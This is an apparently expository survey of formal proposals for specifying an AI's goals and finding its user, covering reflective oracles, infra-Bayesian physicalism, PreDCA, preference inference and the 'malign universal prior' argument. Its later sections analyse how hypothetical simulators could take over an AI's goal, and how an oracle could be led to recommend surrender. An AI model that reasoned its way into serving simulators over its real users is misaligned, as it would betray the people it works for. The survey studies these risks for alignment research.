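Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed closing the gap between the predictor and its hypotheses by giving both access to the same reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the oracle.

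A program could try to defeat the oracle as the contrary program defeated the predictor above. It queries the oracle on whether the program will print 1 with a probability above one half, then does the opposite. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program never prints 1 if the oracle always answers yes, and always prints 1 if the oracle always answers no. But the oracle can avoid the paradox by flipping a coin to choose its answer. The program then prints 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the rules allow either answer in such borderline cases.

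With a reflective oracle, an agent like AIXI can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. The true world can then be one of its hypotheses, so its actions don't have to be treated as an adversary's. Wyeth and Hutter think people may underrate this approach. Some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, so the resulting agent is easier to approximate than anyone has shown AIXI to be. However, the agent still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how it would treat the prospect of improving itself.

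*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles in a broader theory of agents that model one another. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that includes both the agent and its environment. The agent is uncertain about its own actions as well as everything else, and predicts them together. The central assumption, called a "grain of truth", is that the agent's hypotheses include the true universe. If they do, its predictions converge to the truth, even when the world also contains other agents that are learning about it. The oracle makes this assumption possible for a class of hypotheses that includes every computable universe.

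The preference for short programs then gives the agent a strong initial expectation that other machines resemble it. Suppose a universe contains the agent and one other machine, and each takes 1,000 bits to describe. If they have nothing in common, the two descriptions take 2,000 bits. If they are copies, one description and a 20-bit instruction to repeat it are enough. The description of the universe with copies is 980 bits shorter, so the agent gives that universe a much higher prior probability. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that the universal prior always makes an agent's behaviour informative about its environment.

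One application of the idea is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same AI. Each copy gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so under standard game theory, both should defect. An embedded agent expects its copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates.

These agents can represent themselves and others like them, but it's less clear that a builder could use that ability to state a goal. A universe is still a program that produces a history of actions and observations, with nothing in it labelled "machine" or "operator". A builder might find the machine by tracing the part of the program that produces the actions, but finding the operator is still an ontology identification problem. The theory also assumes an oracle that doesn't exist, so a real machine would have to find its referents with an approximation.

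### Which computations does the universe run?

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) removes the agent's inputs and outputs from the foundations, partly to avoid the extra description length a locator requires and partly because hypotheses about an input channel give the observer an absurdly special place in nature. Ogren (2025), in *non monotonic infra bayesian physicalism*, gives the example of an agent that takes seriously the idea that a constant of physics will double if all the pixels of its camera ever turn the same colour. That condition takes only a few bits to describe in terms of the agent's input, but a great many in terms of particles and fields, because a camera is a complicated object with no special role in physics. An agent that describes the world in physical terms therefore gives the idea very little weight.

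In the new theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical world and what programs output. Mathematics determines every program's output, but an agent can still be uncertain because it doesn't have time to run every program.

Suppose two programs, P and Q, each print 0 or 1. We write 10 to mean that P prints 1 and Q prints 0, so the four possible combinations are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The physical world consists of one lamp, which is lit if P prints 1 and dark if P prints 0, whatever Q prints.

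An ordinary Bayesian agent would give each of the four combinations a probability. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead hold a set of probability distributions without treating any as more likely than the others. It judges each action by its worst expected result across the set. Kosoy and Appel want this because an agent inside the universe is smaller than the universe and can't hold a complete description of it. In the example, the agent knows nothing about P or Q, so its set contains every distribution over the four combinations, and the lamp matches P in all of them.

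The bridge transform is a mathematical operation that determines which programs such a world runs. It does this by finding which combinations the state of the lamp could leave open. The world counts as running a program if every combination left open gives the same output for that program. To test a proposed set of combinations, we replace the true combination with each of the others in the set and leave the lamp unchanged. The set passes only if the hypothesis allows every replacement. The table shows this test when the true combination is 10, so the lamp is lit.

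| Combinations left open | Programs the world would be running | Does the set pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 00, 01, 10, 11 | Neither | No, because P can't print 0 while the lamp is lit |
| 00, 10 | Q only | No, for the same reason |
| 10, 11 | P only | Yes |
| 10 | P and Q | Yes |

So the world definitely runs P, because the lamp shows its output, and it may or may not run Q.

Physical traces are often less reliable than this lamp. Suppose there is only P, and the lamp is lit 90% of the time if P prints 1 and 20% of the time if P prints 0. These probabilities differ by 70 percentage points. Kosoy and Appel prove that the largest probability of P not running is then 30%, which is 100% minus that difference. If the lamp were equally likely to be lit in both cases, the maximum would be 100%.

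The example also shows why the theory needs sets of distributions. Suppose the agent were an ordinary Bayesian who gave each combination a probability of one quarter. 10 and 11 could both stay open when the lamp is lit only if replacing 10 with 11 were allowed. But that replacement would add 10's quarter to 11's, giving 11 a half when the hypothesis permits only a quarter. Only sets containing a single combination pass, so the world counts as running Q even though nothing depends on Q. The same happens with any single distribution, so under the transform nearly every program always counts as running. With the full set of distributions, the replacement is allowed because the agent's set already includes a distribution that gives 11 a half.

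### A machine that finds itself by its source code

An agent of this kind has its own source code on the list of programs. It has had a certain history of experiences if the world runs that code with that history as input. "This machine" therefore refers to whatever runs the code, with no need for a boundary or a locator. A hypothesis may describe a world that contains one copy of the agent, several or none. The agent's choices make no difference in a world without a copy, so it plans mainly for worlds in which it exists. If a theory explains why the agent exists, the agent can therefore treat that as a reason to rely on the theory. AIXI can't do this because it assumes that it exists.

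Goals are also about which computations the world runs. To define a goal about diamonds, the builder picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning. A history containing diamonds counts as real if the world runs the computations that make up that history in the chosen theory. The goal isn't defined in terms of the agent's current model of physics, so it still refers to something when that model changes. Kosoy and Appel work this out for patterns in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. They don't know how to handle a theory of physics that involves chance.

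If only computations matter, a person is the same person in a brain or in a supercomputer. Ogren considers this an advantage, because an agent that cares about simulated people will avoid running cruel simulations while it thinks. It's a drawback for a builder who wants the goal to refer to the biological Alice rather than to a simulated copy, because the goal would have to distinguish them by the other computations around them.

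The phrase "this machine" can be defined exactly because the machine's builders know its code, but nobody has the code of its user. Kosoy later devised a protocol for finding the user, which depends on infra-Bayesian physicalism.

Kosoy and Appel prove that their theory agrees with the ordinary one in a simple case. If the world has a boundary around the agent, and nothing outside simulates the agent in situations that don't occur, an agent with a selfish goal evaluates its options as it would in the ordinary theory. Faster learning was part of the motivation for the new theory, but they haven't proved that their agents learn faster than ordinary ones. Their theorems mostly cover finite lists of programs and physical states. A year after publication, Kosoy reported little progress on the theory's open problems but hadn't found any new ones.

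### Why more computation can't be worse

In the lamp example, the bridge transform established that the world runs P but couldn't rule out that it also runs Q. Kosoy and Appel designed it this way because a closer look at the lamp might reveal a faint flicker that depends on Q, and they want closer looks to narrow down the agent's beliefs rather than contradict them.

Suppose Q simulates someone in agony, and the goal gives a loss of 1 if the world runs Q and 0 if it doesn't. The agent judges each action by its worst case, and the transform always allows the case in which Q runs. Every action therefore has an expected loss of 1, and the agent has no reason to prevent the agony.

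To be useful, a goal must never rank a world as worse because it runs more computations, as long as their outputs stay the same. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. It implies that the total destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and that adding a separate world never makes things worse, however terrible life in that world is. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, it implies that nothing is worse than death and that extra copies of itself are never bad.

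People don't seem to have preferences like these, since most of us can imagine a fate worse than death. In her later review, Kosoy calls this conflict the strongest objection to the theory and says every solution she knows of requires accepting something strange. One possibility is that people aren't physicalists, and a theory of their values has to include some false beliefs about their place in the world. Another is that no agent can be sure death is the end, so a preference for death over torture could reflect some hope of an afterlife. Or perhaps we should accept the principle.

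Kosoy and Appel also suggest that the practical damage might be small. An AI that followed a person's values except where the principle overrode them would go wrong if it had to choose between destruction and something worse, but a great deal must already have gone wrong for it to face that choice. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and some bad. They think it would usually have no incentive to do so, but mention that an AI seeking a compromise between several users could make a world for each, and Alice's world might contain atrocities against Bob. This exception is worrying because an AI that serves many people has to make compromises all the time.

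Ogren removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. The new version keeps only the descriptions in which the world runs no more computations than the evidence requires, plus whatever is needed to keep the result consistent. In the table, it keeps "P only" and drops "P and Q". The agent can now conclude that the world doesn't run Q, so a goal can count running Q as bad. Ogren proves that the result is always a consistent hypothesis about which computations the world runs, and that applying the transform again to such a hypothesis changes nothing.

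Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change earlier and called it an easy way out. Suppose the agent discovers a second lamp that shows Q's output. Under their version, the agent had left open whether the world runs Q and now learns that it does, whereas under the changed version it had ruled Q out and has to reverse that conclusion. They expected such reversals to damage the agent's ability to learn in some way, though they didn't prove it. People often make similar corrections, such as when they find someone in a house they thought was empty. For a goal that is supposed to refer to human values, occasionally having to reverse a conclusion seems a smaller defect than being unable to count any suffering as worse than nothing.

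## Can a formal definition find the user and what the user wants?

Nobody has the source code of an AI's user, but she has properties that files and diamonds lack. She pursues goals, and the AI wouldn't exist if she had acted differently. A builder might define "the user" as whatever has both properties, let the AI find her, and have it infer her goals from what she does.

### Asking distant superintelligences

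*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) is an early proposal to find agents by description, though the agents are superintelligent AIs that other civilisations may have built, rather than the user. It was meant as a fallback in case nobody works out how to specify human values in time. Our AI would follow the lead of these alien AIs, in the hope that some of them have values close to ours. In one version, it looks for them in its own model of the world and works out what each would reply if a message appeared asking for a program to run. The message is never sent, so the goal refers to a hypothetical answer, as in Christiano's proposal and QACI.

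To write this goal down, a builder needs three things that Bostrom didn't have: an agent detector that works on a world-model the AI hasn't developed yet, a way to put a hypothetical question to whatever the detector finds, and a filter that keeps only AIs that arose independently. Without the filter, an alien AI could increase its influence by copying itself.

He also suggested a version in which the builder has less to specify. The AI would want other superintelligences to create a certain small data file, and would offer them some influence over its actions in return. The parties would never communicate, so each would have to predict what the other would do. A file is easier to specify than an agent because a builder can describe a data structure without assuming much about physics. In both versions, the builder must still specify everything needed to pick out the aliens who supply the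 values, and nothing ensures that those values are good for us.

### Measuring how well a program pursues a goal

An agent detector needs a test for agents. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for a measure of intelligence that would apply to people, dogs, robots and chatbots alike. They score an agent by how much reward it gets across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones:

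intelligence of π = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π) over all environments μ.

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does in every situation. V is the agent's expected total reward in the environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score.

This measures ability but doesn't reveal what an agent wants, because every environment comes with its own reward. Kosoy and Appel adapted the idea by fixing a utility function U and asking how unlikely it is that a policy picked at random would do as well. For a program G, they define

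g(G, U) = −log₂ (the probability that a random policy does at least as well by U as G's own policy).

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as the program, g is 10 bits. To decide which goal a program G has, Kosoy scores each candidate goal U as g(G, U) − K(U), where K(U) is the goal's complexity. Each extra bit of score doubles the odds that U is the program's goal, and a program with a high score for some U counts as an agent. Without subtracting K(U), any object, even a table, would count as a highly intelligent agent because it perfectly achieves the goal of being exactly what it is.

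Suppose Alice orders lunch on thirty days from a menu of eight dishes, two of them vegetarian, and always picks a vegetarian one. Someone ordering at random would do this with probability (1/4)³⁰, so g is 60 bits. If "eat vegetarian food" takes 20 bits to state, its score is 40. But suppose Alice also habitually takes the first vegetarian dish on the list. "Eat the first vegetarian dish on the list" takes perhaps 25 bits to state, and someone ordering at random would match it with probability (1/8)³⁰. Its g is 90 bits and its score is 65, so the test favors it by 2²⁵ to 1 and mistakes Alice's habit for her goal.

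One commenter on the protocol raised an extreme form of this problem. If a person makes more choices in her life than the number of bits needed to describe her brain, the best-scoring goal may be "do exactly what this brain would do". Drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior, as Kosoy and Appel recommend, solves the problem. A random policy then matches Alice's habit with probability at least about 2⁻²⁵, so g is at most about 25 bits and the score is at most about zero. The same argument applies to copying her whole brain.

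The drawback of this change is that the plain vegetarian goal now also scores close to zero, because a short program can follow it too. The test gives a clear result only for goals that are short to state but hard to achieve with a short program. Winning at chess might be an example, if the measure also penalises policies that search through every possible game. Kosoy's version does take account of how much computation a policy needs.

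### Finding the people who could have prevented the AI

Kosoy's protocol is called PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". In her later review of infra-Bayesian physicalism, she called PreDCA the most promising direction she knew for solving alignment. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI goes through these steps:

1. Use the bridge transform to find out which programs the universe runs.
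2. Test which of those programs are agents, and what their utility functions are.
3. Find the AI's precursors. An agent is a precursor if some policy it could have followed would have kept the AI's code from ever running.
4. Discard the hypothesis if any precursor is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI.
5. Decide which of the remaining precursors are human, and combine their utility functions.

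Alice is a precursor because she could have refused to write the code. The fourth step guards against hypotheses in which someone simulates the AI's world to influence it, since the simulator would also be a precursor. The AI then combines the surviving hypotheses' results, either by putting the utility functions on a common scale or by taking a vote on what to do, with each hypothesis weighted in proportion to its prior probability.

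The AI can't create a more convenient user for itself, because an agent whose existence depends on what the AI does doesn't count as a precursor. It also gains nothing by changing Alice's mind, since the definition refers to Alice as she was before the AI existed. The drawback is that if she changes her mind on her own, the AI will respect this only if the earlier Alice would have wanted it to. The AI also has to work out what the earlier Alice was like. A commenter asked what happens if someone erases or fakes the evidence. The reply was that a very capable AI could probably work out the truth from other traces, and that one too weak to do so would be less dangerous anyway.

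The third step has a technical problem. If a hypothesis specifies that Alice builds the AI, then "suppose she doesn't" contradicts it, and the test gives no usable answer. Kosoy addresses this by also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave open whether the AI gets built. She still lists possible holes in the definition of a precursor among her main concerns.

Another problem is that there are too many precursors. Alice's great-grandmother, like many of her other ancestors, could have prevented the AI by staying single. Kosoy noted that the original protocol might serve every human who ever lived, and perhaps some earlier hominids. She therefore proposed to pick out the user by causal closeness. Her proposal measures how much another agent's observations would reveal about a random action by the AI, and how much the AI's observations would reveal about a random action by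 that agent. The user should be the precursor who can affect the AI, and be affected by it, with the least delay. The two directions differ because Alice can read every symbol on the AI's screen, but the AI can't detect every signal in her nerves. Kosoy suggested fixing the delay so that only the user should qualify, then choosing the agent with the strongest connection.

In the discussion of Soto (2022), *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, Kosoy described a rule that counts every agent within a certain threshold as a user. The response was that simulators might arrange their world so that they were inside the threshold and the real user was outside it. So the revised protocol still seems to need a filter, which is its weakest part. Kosoy hoped to use a rough classifier based on the agents' intelligence and computing power, a crude model of the human brain, and whatever people know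 about other AIs. But she had no concrete plan, and said it would require contributions from outside computer science.

She later suggested that the filter might be unnecessary. She conjectures that two agents who share a universe, observe each other closely and start from similar priors will come to compatible beliefs. Alice should then accept any hypothesis that the AI accepts, and the user would be Alice in all of them. However, the conjecture might hold only if the two agents also have similar goals. That would make the argument circular, because the AI is supposed to get its goal from the Alice it has found.

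PreDCA derives more of its reference from its formal definition than QACI does, since nobody has to plant a file or record a brain. If the theory works, it determines which agents exist, which of them could have prevented the AI, and which is closest. The builder still chooses the classifier, the threshold, the random policies used for comparison and the rule for combining goals. Mistakes in these choices would be hard to correct, because once the AI is confident it has found the user, it will defer to her only as far as the inferred utility function requires. Kosoy hopes tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce this danger.

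### One pattern of behaviour, many possible goals

An AI that has found the right person still has to separate her goals from her mistakes. Stuart Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* illustrates the difficulty with a simple agent that presses button 0. The agent switches to button 1 if someone else presses a third button, X, and switches back if they press X again.

The agent may want to press button 0, so that X works like coercive brain surgery. It may instead want to press button 1, so that X frees it from an annoying obligation. Or X may change which button it enjoys. We already know the agent's complete program, so further observation can't help us choose among these interpretations. One commenter replied that the question doesn't apply to such a device, any more than it applies to a retractable pen. Armstrong answered that irrelevant factors sway many human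 values in much the same way, especially values we haven't examined.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an AI can't work out what a person wants just by preferring the simplest explanation of her behaviour. The universal prior, which is the most general way to prefer simple explanations, doesn't solve this. The paper models a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. The pair fits if p applied to R gives her actual policy. The paper assumes that the AI already knows what she would do in every situation, so the problem isn't a lack of data.

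Suppose Alice intends to be asleep by eleven but usually stays up until one. The table lists five pairs that fit her behaviour perfectly. The lengths are invented, based on the assumption that her policy takes a million bits to describe.

| Explanation | Planner | What Alice wants | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Pursues her goals but gives in to temptation | More sleep | 1,005,000 |
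| Plausible, reversed | Flips the reward, then plans as above | Less sleep | 1,005,010 |
| Rational | Always picks the action with the most reward | Exactly what she does | 1,000,050 |
| Anti-rational | Always picks the action with the least reward | The opposite of what she does | 1,000,060 |
| Indifferent | Ignores the reward | Nothing | 1,000,020 |

The last three are about as short as any explanation can be. Given any pair that fits, a short piece of code can run the planner on the reward and recover Alice's policy. A little more code turns the policy into one of these three. For the rational pair, the code gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. For the anti-rational pair, it also puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward. For the indifferent pair, it makes a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward is. So each of the three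 is longer than the shortest pair that fits by at most the length of this conversion code.

The plausible pair is probably longer, because it also has to specify how far each of Alice's choices falls short of what she wants. For example, experiments have found that people offer different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and that the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. A plausible pair must include the size of this error for each person and product. People also disagree about what counts as an error, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them, so any particular set of judgements about errors contains information that isn't in the behaviour. Given the lengths in the table, the prior favours the rational explanation over the plausible one by 2⁴⁹⁵⁰ to 1.

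Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined "plausible". The problem would remain even if the conjecture were false, because the reversed version of the plausible pair differs from it by only two minus signs. No reasonable measure of length can separate the two, and an AI that served the reversed goal would work against everything Alice wants.

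### What would break the tie?

A different measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. A penalty for running time leaves the indifferent pair in place, because that pair runs as fast as the policy itself. The rational pair looks slow, since its planner has to check every possible action against the policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann describe a programming trick that makes the other two pairs nearly as fast as the indifferent one. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, fails because each of the three pairs has one trivial part. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but not a mixture that treats Alice as indifferent in some situations and rational in the rest.

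Looking inside Alice's head may help more. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but her opponent Bob is betting with great confidence. She calls, which has two possible explanations. She may want his money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be convinced by his confidence that he will. If her decision procedure estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, she wants the money. If it estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are bad, she wants to flatter him. This works only if we know which part of her brain represents "chance of winning", so it depends on solving ontology identification for brains.

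Another approach is to assume that practice brings people's behaviour closer to what they want. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagines a toddler who can choose between a cupcake and a cricket. We learn little from her first choice, but if she reliably takes the cupcake by the fiftieth meal, we can infer under this assumption that she prefers it. The assumption is weaker than full rationality and often true, but it fails for a smoker whose habit becomes more regular every year while she wishes she could stop.

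Researchers who infer goals from behaviour usually assume that people choose better options more often but make random errors. Under this assumption, a systematic bias is misread as a preference, because the person makes the same mistake every time. Armstrong and Mindermann think the right assumptions lie somewhere between this one and simplicity alone. They call them normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a mistake and can't be learned from observation alone. People must already share some of them, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being foolish. The task is therefore still possible despite the result, but somebody has to supply the assumptions.

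PreDCA assumes that success at a goal is evidence of having that goal. This deals with all three simple rival explanations. Under the anti-rational explanation, Alice does as badly as possible by her own goal, so almost any random policy does at least as well and g is about zero. Under the indifferent explanation, g is zero because Alice has no goal and every policy does equally well. The rational explanation amounts to giving Alice the goal of copying her own behaviour, and a simplicity prior over policies keeps g near zero for that goal too.

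The same assumption makes the AI less likely to infer goals that people repeatedly fail to achieve. Alice does worse at getting to sleep by eleven than many random policies would, so an AI that looked only at her nights would conclude that she likes staying up. Other evidence, such as the alarms she sets, might outweigh this. Kosoy points out that her measure doesn't require people to be perfect agents. She suspects that imperfection leaves the utility function somewhat ambiguous, and that the AI could settle the ambiguity arbitrarily or cautiously. The sleep example suggests that arbitrary choices could matter a good deal.

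A commenter on PreDCA raised a similar worry. Suppose two utility functions both value happiness, but one defines it as a chemical state of the brain and the other as what people would mean by it if they were wiser. Ordinary behaviour may serve both about equally well. If the second takes 200 more bits to state, the protocol gives the first 2²⁰⁰ times as much weight, and the AI might put everyone's brain in a vat.

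### Starting with the brains

MetaEthical.AI, a project by the philosopher June Ku, starts with the humans already identified, which is what PreDCA hopes to achieve. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, the paper that introduces it, assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. The program receives the world and the brains as separate inputs, so it doesn't need a locator or a test for precursors.

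For each brain, the program looks for a decision algorithm that describes the brain in terms of beliefs and preferences. The algorithm has to match the brain's causal structure, compress its behaviour well, and be charitable, making the person as coherent and rational as the facts allow. The program then assigns meanings to her thoughts. The most basic thoughts refer to her own sense data, and more complex ones are logical and causal combinations of these, so "diamond" might refer to whatever plays a certain role in causing certain experiences. Finally, the program considers many ways her values might develop and gives more weight to those that better satisfy her own standards for how to decide.

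Ku's requirements should exclude some of the rivals that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. An explanation that treats Alice as indifferent fits her behaviour but probably not the structure of her brain. The reversed explanation is harder to exclude this way, because two minus signs hardly change the structure. The charity requirement excludes it, because it implies that Alice systematically acts against her own wishes. Charity is therefore a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and Ku states it openly.

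The whole definition exists as computer code, which makes it much more explicit than most philosophical theories of meaning. One reader expected it to contain functions that nobody knows how to compute, such as the one that maps each brain to "its rational self's values". Ku replied that only Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and that a finite approximation could replace it, though the rest might take an absurdly long time to run. About 42% of the procedures had automated tests. These were mostly the easier procedures, because code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. Tests can find bugs, but they can't show that charity, compression and causal structure together pick out what Alice means. The project derives her values and the meanings of her words from a model of her brain, but whoever supplies that model has already decided which part of the world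 is Alice.

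## Could simulated or hostile worlds take over the reference?

A definition based on the shortest explanation of a file allows any program that prints the file, including one that simulates a world where strangers faked it. QACI's preference for early world-states and PreDCA's check on precursors are partly defences against this. The worry goes back to 2011, when Christiano warned that a specification of a human based on program length could go wrong if an agent with far greater resources were simulating that human. In a 2016 blog post, he argued that programs containing such agents probably make up the largest part of the universal prior whenever someone uses it to make an important decision. People who accept this call the prior "malign". *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops the argument with estimates and replies to objections.

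### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent agents evolve.
2. Some of these agents want to influence other universes, and realise that they can do so through anyone who relies on the universal prior.
3. They can make some part of their universe match the data that such a person has seen, and later make it differ from what would really have come next.
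4. The program that simulates their universe and reads out that part may be shorter than the honest program, which simulates the person's own universe and reads the data from there.

If all four are true, the simulators' program has more weight than the honest one, and the simulators control the prediction.

Xu supports the first premise with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Programmers who compete to write short code have fitted the game into 6 bytes, or 48 bits, and one of them thinks those 6 bytes contain only about 4 bytes of information. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule about which cell to read, rounds the total up to 16, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The starting pattern is the least certain part of this estimate. A pattern of 10 cells is known to grow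 forever, and one of 12 cells copies itself in a related game, but both are far simpler than a civilisation.

For the second premise, Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. We could control its output by moving iron. This program is too long to have much weight, but the inhabitants of a simpler universe could look for shorter output rules and take control of the few places those rules read. Very few such civilisations need to try, because singling out one in a thousand adds only about 10 bits to the program's length.

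The third premise seems to conflict with the usual defence against strange hypotheses, since a program that gives accurate predictions for a million bits and then gives false ones should be longer than one that stays accurate. Xu replies that the program contains only the laws of a universe, its starting pattern and a rule for reading it. The agents who evolve there come up with the plan to predict well and lie later, so the plan takes no extra code.

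To make the fourth premise plausible, Xu invents an awkward version of Python in which the programmer has to type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and add a single awkward command that runs it. Similarly, describing something by way of a different universe might take less space than describing it directly.

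One critic thinks the plan would fail because the inhabitants of a simulated universe can't tell which part of it the program prints. They would have to guess, and wouldn't even know whether a given change would print a 0 or a 1. Christiano answered that they don't have to know. They can work out which rules for reading their universe are shortest, ignore those whose output they can't affect, and send the same message through many of the others at once. A camera on Earth is also an arbitrary thing for a program to read, and its builders weren't trying to make it easy to find. This answer seems right if the inhabitants can affect the output of at least some of the short rules, but nobody has shown that they can.

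### Comparing the programs in bits

Wei Dai's comparison of the two programs appears in Wyeth (2025), *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Wyeth calls the universe of the person using the prior Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. Wei Dai assumes that both are deterministic and have the same laws. With K for Kolmogorov complexity and a vertical bar for "given", the lengths are:

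honest program: K(laws) + K(Predictoria's starting conditions | laws) + K(locator of the planet)

simulators' program: K(laws) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions | laws) + K(locator of the simulation)

The laws add the same length to both descriptions, so they cancel. The starting conditions should also be about equally long, because Adversaria's civilisation and its computers develop from them and need no separate description. If locating a simulated planet also takes about as many bits as locating a real one, each simulation has about the same weight as the original. A trillion simulations would then outweigh the original by a trillion to one, an advantage of about 40 bits.

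The simulators don't know which universe the user of the prior lives in, so they have to divide their effort among all the worlds they might influence, and only a tiny fraction will go to ours. Suppose they imitate each world in proportion to its weight in the universal prior. It then takes about as many bits to select our world from their output as to describe it directly. Wyeth concludes that the simulators' real advantage is that they only imitate places where somebody makes important decisions, while the honest program has to locate such a place in a universe made up mostly of stars and dust.

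Here is an example with invented lengths, except that 128 bits is Xu's estimate of 16 bytes.

| What the program has to specify | Honest program | Simulators' program, simple world | Simulators' program, complex world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulators' world and where to read it | 0 | 128 | 640 |
| Our world | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| An important observer, rather than any other place | 150 | 0 | 0 |
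| Which important observer | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 1,900 | 1,878 | 2,390 |

With the simple world, the simulation hypothesis has the higher prior by 22 bits, or about four million to one, but with the complex world it has the lower prior by 490 bits. The result depends on whether it takes more bits to single out an important observer in our world than to describe the simulators' world.

Estimates of how many bits the simulators save vary widely. In Christiano's example, one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, and the simulators save about 50 bits. Picking out one atom and one nanosecond in the observable universe takes about 355 bits. If only a few thousand computers ever make decisions that matter, finding one of them takes most of those bits. The honest program wins against Xu's 128 bits if the simulators save 50 bits, but loses if they save most of the 355.

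But the honest program could use a definition of an important observer instead of coordinates, and skip everything else. Wyeth argues that such a definition can't be much longer than a description of Adversaria, because Adversaria is full of intelligent life. An honest program could run Adversaria to get a sample of intelligence, then look for something similar in our universe. The simulators' advantage would then be at most the length of the matching code. Nobody knows how long that code is, but this is a good reason to doubt that the advantage would be huge.

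Xu claims that the simulators can also gain an advantage by concentrating on decisions that matter, perhaps one in a thousand, and on users whose reference machine happens to give the simulators' universe a short description. He guesses that between one user in a million and one in a billion has such a machine, so concentrating on them saves another 20 to 30 bits.

Xu also estimates that it takes at least a million bytes to describe the fact that someone is using a particular version of the prior for an important decision. Xu concludes that a program that fits our data must be at least that long. The simulators' universe takes up only 10 to 1,000 of those bytes, which leaves plenty of room to specify a universe whose simulators are more interested in this particular decision. This part of the argument is weak, because the amount of data doesn't by itself favour the simulators. The honest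 program has to account for the same million bytes and may be able to derive most of them from the laws of physics.

### When the prior defines the goal

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers using an inductor to predict what a human in a sealed room will write after a year of thought. When the year is over, someone feeds the human's actual words into the inductor. If simulators lied about those words, their program is refuted and loses its weight. They can't go on lying after that, but the lie may already have done terrible damage.

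Christiano's definition of a goal depends on what Alice would say in the room, but nobody ever goes in. A program run by simulators can match every scan and then give any answer the simulators like. It never makes a false prediction, because there is no real answer to compare with theirs.

Simulators could control what the AI does even if it knows that it is running in an ordinary building and that the real Alice works down the corridor. The AI's goal is the output of the formula, and if the simulators' program has most of the weight, the "Alice" in the formula is a simulated woman whose answers the simulators can rewrite. An AI that understands this will still carry out what they wrote. Xu discusses a similar case, in which humanity is desperate enough to use the universal prior to construct a utility function that will control the whole future. He expects simulators to care a great deal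 about such a decision, so the function would probably represent some simulated universe. If the simulators make deals with other civilisations, it might include a small share of human values.

A goal that refers to a simulated Alice still comes out as its builder intended if the simulators run her faithfully and leave her alone, because she gives the same answer as the real Alice. The danger is that the simulators have a motive to interfere, since they ran the simulation to influence decisions like this one.

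The effect of a lead also depends on how the definition chooses among programs. A one-bit lead gives the simulators complete control if the definition uses only the shortest program, but two-thirds of the total weight if it mixes programs by weight. In a mixture, a 22-bit lead gives them almost all of it.

### Is it just the simulation argument?

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the universal prior is a distraction. In his story, humanity has an oracle, a superintelligent AI that only makes predictions. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory, and humanity can go to war or give in. People ask the oracle whether their president would approve of each choice ten years later.

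By normal calculations, war would have the better outcome. But the oracle reasons that moments this important are rare in the real world and take little computing power to simulate, so it is probably in a simulation. It also concludes that most civilisations able to run such simulations have values closer to the aliens' than to ours. Those civilisations would show the president approving of surrender and regretting war, to influence real oracles that reason this way. The oracle therefore predicts that surrender will lead to approval, and humanity gives up the territory.

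This is close to the ordinary simulation argument, in which simulated observers outnumber real ones, except that the universal prior gives more weight to observers in places with shorter descriptions. A civilisation can therefore outweigh the real world with a single simulation run at a place with a very short description. Matolcsi doesn't find it intuitive that such places should matter more, but thinks some weighting of this kind is necessary if the universe is infinite, because otherwise we would be comparing infinitely many simulated observers with infinitely many real ones.

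Matolcsi mainly argues that people asked the oracle for the wrong thing. They wanted a good decision, and a decision in the real world affects far more than the same decision in a simulation run with little compute. Even someone who thinks he is probably simulated should therefore act mostly as if he weren't. He says he does this himself. While writing the post, he suspected he was in a short simulation that would end when he finished, but he wouldn't have bet on it, because money would be worthless to him if he won.

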